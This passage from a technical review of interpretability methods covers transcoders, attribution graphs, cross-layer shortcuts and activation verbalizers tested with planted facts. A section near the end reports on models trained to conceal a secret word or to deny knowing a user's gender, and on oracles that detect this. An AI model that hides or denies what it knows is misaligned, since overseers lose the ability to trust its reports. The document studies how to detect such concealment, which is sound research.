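Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a smaller 18-layer research model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

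### From transcoder to replacement model

When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer of the transcoder receives slightly wrong inputs of a kind it never saw in training.

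To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*:

1. They run the original model and save its attention patterns, which are the weights that each position gives to earlier positions, along with its normalisation factors. They hold both fixed.
2. At every layer and position, they subtract the reconstruction from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant error term.

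The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original. As with the detached Jacobian, this follows from the construction, so a transcoder with random weights would match just as well, but with larger error terms.

With these parts held fixed, one feature's effect on the input to another is linear, equal to the first feature's activation multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an *attribution graph*, which connects the prompt's tokens to the output through features and error terms, and then prune it. By default, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

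In one example, the 18-layer model is given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph has two main routes to this answer. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and makes all sports more likely. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads to basketball features, which make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. When the researchers suppressed either the "sport" features or the Michael Jordan features in the real model, "basketball" became much less likely, while the other group of features changed comparatively little.

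This supports a claim about what the two routes do, but it doesn't show where the fact is stored. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" as early as layer 1, but layer 1 is only where the feature reads its input. Its decoders may be approximating the computation of MLPs in any later layer.

Fixing the attention patterns can also hide the step that uses the fact. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" mostly to the letter B in the prompt. It left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that knowledge affected where the model attended. More generally, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations acknowledge that although attribution graphs can trace how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, they can't directly show how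 models store facts in general.

The replacement model's own weights don't depend on the prompt, but a large weight between two features may not reflect a stored fact. This direct weight is the dot product of the later feature's encoder with the sum of the earlier feature's decoders for the layers in between. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in their data. These weights probably have no effect on the replacement model's behavior, let alone the original's.

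### Tests by perturbation

Because the match on a single prompt is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model by disturbing it. In one test, they removed features one at a time from the real model on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted.

The researchers point out that part of this agreement is to be expected. Removing a feature removes its decoder vector from the residual stream, so with attention fixed, the direct effect on the next feature is almost sure to match the graph. The informative test is whether the later, indirect effects also match. In the case studies, the researchers also usually perturbed whole groups of features at once, often had to push them to negative values, and reported the layer where the effect was largest.

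A broader test applies the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compares the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap grew quickly with each further layer, and larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size. Transcoders fitted separately to each layer did about as well on direction. The replacement model is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of a change over a few layers. It is less reliable for tracing how a fact that enters early affects the final answer, because that effect passes through many more layers.

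### A memory that the target lacks

In a real language model, nobody knows the right answer to compare these results with, so researchers have also fitted transcoders to networks whose mechanism they already know.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on a network whose MLP adds known vectors to its output. The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. The paper attributes the difference to a tighter constraint on the transcoder, which has to reproduce how the MLP responds to its inputs, whereas an autoencoder can rebuild the MLP's output from features that are convenient but wrong. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, even though its decoder vectors only roughly matched the true ones.

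Olah shows how this can happen with a simple target that replaces every entry of a vector by its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per entry do this exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For an input of −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, most entries are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons.

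Olah then repeats one input many times in the training data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The target has no special treatment for p. It applies the same rule to each entry as before. But when p makes up just 5% of the data, the transcoder grows a new feature of the form

y += p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

where λ is now a scaling factor inside the feature. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives p · p = 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature adds exactly p to the output. If only the first entry of x is 1, then p · x = 1 and the feature stays off. This lets the transcoder handle p with one active feature instead of three, which the sparsity penalty rewards. The ordinary features for those three entries shift so that they are off when the input is p.

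The transcoder's outputs on the training data are still correct, but its mechanism is wrong, as a small change to the input shows. If the first entry of p drops from 1 to 0.9, the target's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The example transcoder's ReLU gives 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so all three of its outputs drop to 0.9.

Olah finds that a memorising feature needs both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and that the strength of the memorisation depends on the product of the two. Both conditions are common, because researchers always train transcoders for sparsity and ordinary text repeats some passages often. Models also memorise some of those passages, and in those cases a memorising feature correctly reflects the model. Finding one in a transcoder therefore doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

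### Matching Jacobians

The change from 1 to 0.9 suggests a remedy. Near p, the target's Jacobian for the first three entries is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian, with λ = 1, is a matrix in which all nine entries are 1. Olah proposes adding the difference to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive, so the method multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

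K · ‖J_MLP · v − J_transcoder · v‖²

With a suitable constant K, the average of this over many random vectors equals the full difference, and ordinary training software can compute it efficiently. In the toy problem, adding this term removed the memorising feature but left the ordinary features for the first three entries slightly rotated.

The Jacobian of a whole network didn't distinguish network A from network B. The Jacobian of a single ReLU layer is far more informative because it is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term is built from that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering the neurons or rescaling their weights doesn't change the sum. Checking whether the Jacobians match on many inputs therefore tests the mechanism without depending on an arbitrary choice of weights.

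Olah describes the results as preliminary and gives two reasons for caution. A transcoder could artificially improve its match to the Jacobian through features with very large weights and very negative constants. Such features contribute a lot to the Jacobian while barely being active, though a tanh penalty discourages them. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, the Jacobian will have one strong channel for that feature and nine weak ones for the neurons' other uses, which a good description of the feature should leave out.

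Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared Jacobians in the 18-layer model and found that transcoders matched the real MLP less well as they grew larger. Part of the problem is that the Jacobian of a transcoder can't have more channels than there are active features. They propose replacing each feature's fixed output vector with a matrix that acts on the whole input:

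f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_t · V_t · x

The nonlinear function φ switches each matrix U_t · V_t on or off. At the same level of sparsity, this design matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better, and the match was more stable as the design's size increased.

They also suspect that transcoders break general procedures into long lists of special cases. For addition, transcoders have features for cases such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", while other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a few simple operations. A list like this looks like memorised sums even if the model has a general method.

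### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah's example concerns a single layer. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, ask what happens to a computation that takes two. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

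e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same goes for g and h with c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the two results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

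Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it replaced a two-step calculation with a one-step lookup table. Only eight features in its first layer were ever active, and none in its second. Four of the eight each respond to one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and write the intermediate results and the final answer directly. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs.

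Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly and kept the two steps. The second layer's transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was true.

This is the same problem as with networks A and B. A researcher who relied on the cross-layer transcoder would conclude that the first layer determines the answer, even though the network also needs the second layer. Fitting each layer separately removed that ambiguity, but letting features write to later layers brings it back.

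An intervention can expose the error. On the input in the table's first row, setting e to 0 changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, because the second layer receives only one positive result. In the lookup table, the answer doesn't depend on e, so it would stay at 1.

High prediction agreement can't rule out this kind of error. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a small language model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. From this it concludes that poor decomposition can't explain why the study found no circuits of a certain kind at that scale. But in the XOR network, the transcoder missed the second step even though agreement was 100%.

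### Why extra decoders cost so little

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. The transcoder already needs active features in the first layer to reproduce that layer's output. It can then produce the second layer's output either by giving one of those features another decoder or by activating a new feature in the second layer.

If the penalty only counts active features, it doesn't rise when a feature gains a decoder for a second layer. The tanh penalty rises a little. Suppose every activation, every decoder's length and the constants c and λ are 1. A feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. Joining a second decoder to the first, at right angles, gives a vector of length √2, so the penalty rises to tanh(√2) = 0.89. The second decoder adds 0.13, while a new feature in the second layer would have added 0.76. In general, the combined length of N equally long decoders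 is only √N times the length of one.

A lookup table usually needs many more entries than a calculation needs steps. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the network would need 21 neurons, while a table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases alone. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be impossible for some larger problems, and that their network, with only 16 inputs, may not be representative. However, a transcoder with millions of features could hold many entries.

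### Early layers in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

If shortcuts are common in language models, a cross-layer transcoder should have its active features concentrated in early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer in a matching setup, the number of active features was similar across layers.

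They then computed attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the direct and indirect contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

Some of this concentration is intended. Models often strengthen the same signal over many layers, and a cross-layer transcoder is meant to represent it once, at the layer where it first appears. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". Separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not show this. Ameisen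 and colleagues acknowledge that if these features reinforce each other in the real model too, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful on this point.

The pattern isn't universal, either. In describing one training method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others report that the number of active features generally rose with depth and then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

The same report found that cross-layer transcoders generally had a higher *replacement score* than separate ones, even with equal numbers of parameters. This score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt instead of to error terms. Error terms can enter at every step in a graph, so a graph that skips steps may score higher for that reason alone. The score can also fall while agreement on outputs improves, as it did (from 0.723 to 0.705) when the researchers trained a set of transcoders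 further to match GPT-2's predictions.

### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The MIT licence, a short legal text included with a lot of software, lists what users may do with the software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues used both kinds of transcoder to find out how the model makes this prediction.

With separate transcoders, two groups of features combine to give the answer. One makes any form of "sell" more likely, including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and makes more such verbs likely. A wider circuit responds to "and/or" and the subject of software licences, and some direct connections from the licence's own words may reflect memorisation. On this account, the model mostly uses general knowledge of grammar and context, with a small memorised correction.

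The cross-layer transcoder also has features that favour "sell" and one that is active at exactly the commas in this list. But these features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. If the transcoder is right, the model has memorised the text and looks up the next word. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in it to the present-tense features.

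The two tools therefore give different results about what knowledge the model uses, and in which layers. To check that the present-tense features were general, the researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same change shifted verbs to the "-ing" form in a licence the researchers made up.

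These results are good evidence that the model has a general way of controlling verb form. They are weaker evidence that it uses this to complete the MIT licence, because pushing the features to negative values could change the verb even if a memorised lookup had supplied "sell". Lange and colleagues say that they can't be certain which account is right. The model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is correct and the separate transcoders show intermediate steps that the model doesn't take.

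However, both toy examples make the memorisation account weaker evidence. Olah's transcoder falsely showed memorisation of repeated inputs, and a licence that appears in many software projects is that kind of input. The penalty on cross-layer transcoders also favours lookups over intermediate steps, so a cross-layer transcoder might well show a lookup here whatever the model did. Lange mentions in a reply to a comment that cross-layer transcoders do badly on memorised sequences, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly because those sequences ought to be the easiest. Lange adds that the group couldn't explain why.

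Lange and colleagues describe a potentially useful test that breaks the connection between an early layer and a later one. This should leave the behaviour mostly intact if several layers merely strengthen one signal, but destroy it if the later layer depends on an intermediate result. They applied the test to the XOR network, where each value has its own direction and the connection is easy to cut, but not to the licence.

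### Whether wrong steps matter if the predictions are right

One commenter on the study argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the XOR transcoder on inputs other than −1 and 1. Lange liked the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could give the same correct answer for every pair of numbers they multiply, even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

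The XOR network itself gives a good example. An ideal lookup table for its answer would have four features, one for each true case, such as

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. The sum of the four features equals i on those sixteen inputs. It also equals i for every other set of inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. They can disagree only outside that range. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, for example, the network gives 1 and the table gives 0. A test on fractional inputs would not have detected this table, while setting e to 0 does so at once. (The trained transcoder is less tidy than the ideal table and might have failed the commenter's test.)

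The commenter's position is reasonable for claims about function, such as predictions of what a model will do. It doesn't work for claims about storage, because finding or changing the weights that hold a fact requires knowing which layer does what, even if another arrangement would give the same answers on every input.

### Proposed fixes

The most direct fix is to make the penalty add up the lengths of a feature's decoders, instead of joining them into one vector and taking its length. The total for N decoders of equal length then grows in proportion to N, not √N. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already used this formula for *crosscoders*, which are sparse dictionaries that read from and reconstruct several layers at once.

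Lange and colleagues had not tried the change, but Hansen reports testing it informally on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models. The change made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

The tanh may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, the penalty for a feature with two decoders of length 1 would now be tanh(2) = 0.96 instead of 0.89. The extra decoder adds 0.20, still far less than the 0.76 for a new feature. However the lengths are combined, the penalty for a feature can't exceed λ, so a feature already near this limit can gain decoders with very little added penalty.

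Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers and a limit of five, this would greatly reduce the number of decoders and rule out the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip steps within its range. Researchers could also penalise large differences in activity between layers, though this might force features into layers that do little. A more direct approach would reward features whose activations follow those of the model's real neurons, which would tie the transcoder to the model's internal state as well as its outputs.

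### Features that match real neurons

Some transcoder features closely match individual neurons without any such reward. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared each feature's encoder and decoder with the incoming and outgoing weights of individual neurons. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron.

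Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these made up 6% to 37% of the features in comparable transcoders, a share that rose with model size. But they were active much more often than other features and accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations.

Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the real computation. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was only about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In most configurations, most of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, which is close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480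 when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Neuron features are better suited to locating storage than the other fitted objects discussed so far, because each one corresponds to particular weights in the model. If a feature for a fact is also a neuron feature, researchers can test the neuron directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did something similar for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP. They found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

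Facts may be harder, because neuron features in Gemma 3 4B made up almost none of the activations in early layers and became common only around the middle, while Hernandez and colleagues describe MLPs in the first half of the model adding facts about a person. Neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, especially when they are only moderately active. In one case, the features for the colour red each combined two to four neurons and were easier to interpret than any of those neurons. The low Jacobian similarity of the remaining features doesn't show whether such combinations are real, since it measures only the response to very small changes.

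Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model's computation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results raise the question of whether a transcoder is needed. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders outperform a model's own neurons when researchers keep only the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result in Gemma 3 4B, but then fitted a linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept. The corrected neurons predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP's output vector less accurately. Some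 of what a transcoder learns in order to reconstruct that vector therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

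## Experiments in which researchers planted the knowledge

Olah could tell that the memorising feature belonged to the transcoder, because the target only computed absolute values and had memorised nothing. Researchers can't be as sure with a real fact, such as the instrument Miles Davis played, because any large language model may have learned it. This is a particular problem for verbalizers, which are language models themselves. A verbalizer that outputs "trumpet" when given the activation at "Davis" may have decoded "trumpet" from the activation, or it may have decoded only "Davis" and supplied the instrument from its own weights.

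Researchers can separate these two cases by inventing a fact and choosing which model learns it. Suppose they train the target, the model under study, on texts in which a made-up man, Gravos Brixuna, plays a made-up sport, Zephyrball, and keep these texts from the verbalizer. If the verbalizer can then name the sport, it must have got the answer from the target's activations. If they instead teach the fact only to the verbalizer, a correct answer can't have come from the target.

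### Two ways to put an activation into words

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran experiments of this kind on two types of verbalizer.

*Patchscopes* needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Researchers run the target on a text and copy the activation at the last token. They then run the verbalizer on a prompt such as "The professional sport played by x", replace the activation at "x" with the copied one, and let the verbalizer continue the text. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, which gave 32 answers. They counted the result as correct if any of the 32 contained the right word.

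*Latent interpretation tuning*, or LIT, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Most of the training questions, such as "How will the assistant express itself?", are about how an assistant will behave in a conversation. The verbalizer receives the activations of every token at one layer and gives a single answer.

### Tests that the input text is enough to pass

Earlier studies had tested both methods on six relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues repeated these tests and added a baseline in which the verbalizer saw the target's input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, the baseline's average accuracy was 0.64. LIT also scored 0.64, and Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline was ahead of both, at 0.68 compared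 with 0.61 and 0.27. (The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. Running the same jobs in a different order raised the Llama average from 0.38 to 0.49.)

This result doesn't show whether LIT answered from its own knowledge or the other model's. The two models were copies and knew the same facts, so LIT would have scored about the same either way.

A verbalizer that receives only activations could still work from the input text if it can recover the text from them. Pimentel and colleagues had argued that this is possible in principle, and Li and colleagues did it by training a copy of Llama to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. The copy reproduced the text almost word for word when given the activations of all tokens. A smaller model, T5, was given a single activation and recovered the general sense but not the details. For example, it turned "Pizza Hut Park" into "the Emirates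 Stadium".

An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed texts. With texts rebuilt from all the activations, it again averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With texts rebuilt from one activation, it did at least as well as Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but clearly worse on athletes and constellations. Recovering the text is therefore enough to explain LIT's scores on this dataset, but only some of Patchscopes' scores.

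The wording of the question can also override the activations. In one case, the activations came from a text about a New Zealand coin, and the question stated that the currency must be a different one. LIT replied that the currency was "indeed the Shekel".

### PersonaQA

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the target on them. This dataset, *PersonaQA*, has three versions:

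- In the original, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names and attributes are the same but the pairings are random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. Like the control tasks for probes, this removes any link that one could guess.
- In the fantasy version, both are invented, as with Gravos Brixuna and Zephyrball.

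The target then processed "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the verbalizer had to give the attributes from the resulting activations.

Although LIT had never seen the biographies, it named the right country 72% of the time in the original version. In the shuffled version, its accuracy fell to 3%. Li and colleagues found that 94% of its answers about the shuffled target matched the countries in the original dataset. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, for example, but LIT still gave the country that the name suggested. Its accuracy on the original version is therefore weak evidence of what the target knew.

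In the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. The target model completed sentences about these people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, so its weights did hold the facts.

A score of zero could mean that the verbalizers were unable to express facts they hadn't learned themselves. It could also mean that the activations lacked the facts, because "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention sport and the target may not have retrieved the answer. Distinguishing these explanations requires a separate test of whether the activations contained the facts.

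### Scores from a short list of answers

Li and colleagues included such a test in a second experiment with 200 invented people. They taught the target about all 200 and the verbalizer about 160, then used the other 40 for testing. They also trained a logistic probe for each attribute on the target's activations for the 160 people. This time they gave each attribute at most ten possible values, so that its probe would have enough training examples of each value.

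In another condition, the researchers taught the invented facts only to the verbalizer and used an ordinary Llama as the target. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six attributes, with the average in brackets.

| Who learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 0.18–0.47 (0.35) | 0.15–0.33 (0.24) | 0.18–0.38 (0.25) |
| Verbalizer only | 0.24–0.50 (0.37) | 0.12–0.45 (0.27) | not applicable |

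Li and colleagues point out that a faithful verbalizer should score zero when the target lacks the relevant knowledge. They conclude that the verbalizer's answers came from its own knowledge rather than the target's.

But some of these scores could come from guessing. With at most ten possible answers, a random guess is right at least 10% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer may do better. Patchscopes also gets 32 attempts. If ten answers were equally common, five independent guesses would include the right one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), which is more than Patchscopes averaged in either condition. The verbalizer had learned which sports exist in the invented world, so it could name one of them for any person.

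The results also fit guessing better than memory of the individual people. When the verbalizer was asked directly about people from its training texts, it completed sentences about their favourite sport with 97% accuracy. When it was used as a LIT verbalizer to read an ordinary Llama, it got only 26% of the sports right, although Li and colleagues describe this as a test on names it knew.

The researchers had checked for a similar effect in the shuffled dataset, where Patchscopes scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games. They asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without giving it any activations, and counted the question as correct if any of the answers was right. Llama scored 19% on both topics.

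Comparing the two rows shows that teaching the facts to the target didn't raise the average for either method, so there is no sign that either was reading the target's knowledge. However, the probe did no better than LIT. Li and colleagues think the probe's score probably reflects information in the activations, but with 40 test people and so few possible answers, the score is weak evidence of this. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the activations at the name contained anything for a verbalizer to read.

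### When a planted fact becomes readable at the name

Earlier experiments had shown that this depends on how the model learned the facts. Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) trained language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including the person's birth date, university and employer. The study then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about the rest.

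The results depended heavily on how the biographies were written. Part 3.2 of the same series reports that models trained on a single biography per person answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, even though their training data included every fact. Accuracy was over 96.6% when the same facts appeared in several differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in varying order.

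Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to explain the difference. When the biographies varied, the probes could recover the facts from the activations at the person's name. Otherwise, the information was spread over other tokens in the biography. This makes sense because the model can learn to predict a person's employer from the whole passage if the same five sentences always come before it, but the name is the only constant cue when the order and wording keep changing.

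A model trained on one biography per person can therefore store a fact in its weights even if the fact can't be read from its activations at the person's name. If a probe or verbalizer fails there, the model may only need a different prompt to retrieve the fact, so the failure is not good evidence that the weights lack it.

The timing of the questions also matters. When the researchers mixed them in with the biographies from the start of training, accuracy on the test questions was over 85% even with one biography per person.

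### Activation oracles

PersonaQA gave each person 500 texts, so a lack of variety probably wasn't the reason for the zeros. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, suspected that the verbalizers had simply had too narrow a training. They trained LIT-style verbalizers, which they call *activation oracles*, on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions an assistant had received (64,000 examples)
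- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive (336,000)
- predicting the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from (600,000)

The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like from ordinary text.

The oracle reads an activation v through a placeholder token in its prompt. If h is the oracle's own activation at that token after an early layer, the method replaces it with

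h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

which adds v after scaling it to the same length as h. The oracle can then read activations of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from the original model. They then trained a copy of that model on invented biographies and applied the oracle to the copy without training the oracle further. Neither the oracle nor the prompt contained the planted facts, so the design answers Li and colleagues' objection.

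Their own version of PersonaQA used 100 people with shuffled attributes. On three open models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. Guessing is less of a concern here than in Li and colleagues' second experiment, because many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people and the oracle had one attempt. The oracles therefore seem to have extracted some planted facts from the target, but they missed most of them.

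The targets' own knowledge was also fragile. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets they were reading. So a verbalizer can sometimes extract a fact that the model itself fails to use when asked directly.

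Even a correct answer gives only limited information about where a fact is stored. Karvonen and colleagues planted the facts by adding a small trainable update to every linear layer of the target. The oracle read activations from halfway through the model, so a correct answer, like a probe's success, shows only that the updates before that point were enough to supply the fact.

### Secret words and false alarms

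Another test uses models that conceal what they have learned. Karvonen and colleagues applied an oracle to 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. With a model that had learned the user's gender but would deny knowing it, the oracle was right 97% of the time, though there were only two possible answers. In two of three such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best methods based on prompting alone.

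A hit rate means little unless we know how often the verbalizer mentions the same word when it wasn't planted. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures this in models with different planted words. The verbalizer describes the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and the study counts how often these descriptions mention each word, including words planted in other models. Such false alarms, in which a description mentions another model's word, were rare for most words. But in Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different planted word. "Song" was also a frequent false alarm. The paper concludes that these two words had looked like unusual successes mainly because they are generic.

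Karvonen and colleagues also note that they didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often guess without indicating it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. If the researcher can list the possible answers, the best method is to have the oracle score each one. If not, the most reliable measure is how often twenty sampled answers agree, and tuning it takes only five known secret words. These estimates help a researcher decide which answers to trust, but they don't make the oracle more accurate.

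### Verbalizers that learn from reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder learns to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild it from the description. Unlike an oracle, it doesn't need training questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on three Claude models. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, up from 30% to 40% at the start of the main training.

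The descriptions also became more informative on five tests, such as identifying a user's occupation from context. But the researchers acknowledge that a language model given the input text would probably score highly on all five. Li and colleagues had found the same weakness in earlier tests.

Some of the other evidence is harder to explain by the input text. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Nobody had planted this behaviour on purpose, but the training data provided a similar check on the descriptions.

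The researchers also tested descriptions by intervening on the model. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This supports a function claim about how the model represented the reward.

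Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common throughout training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than those that didn't.

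They also tested whether reconstruction could detect false claims. This bears on Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and false claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction.

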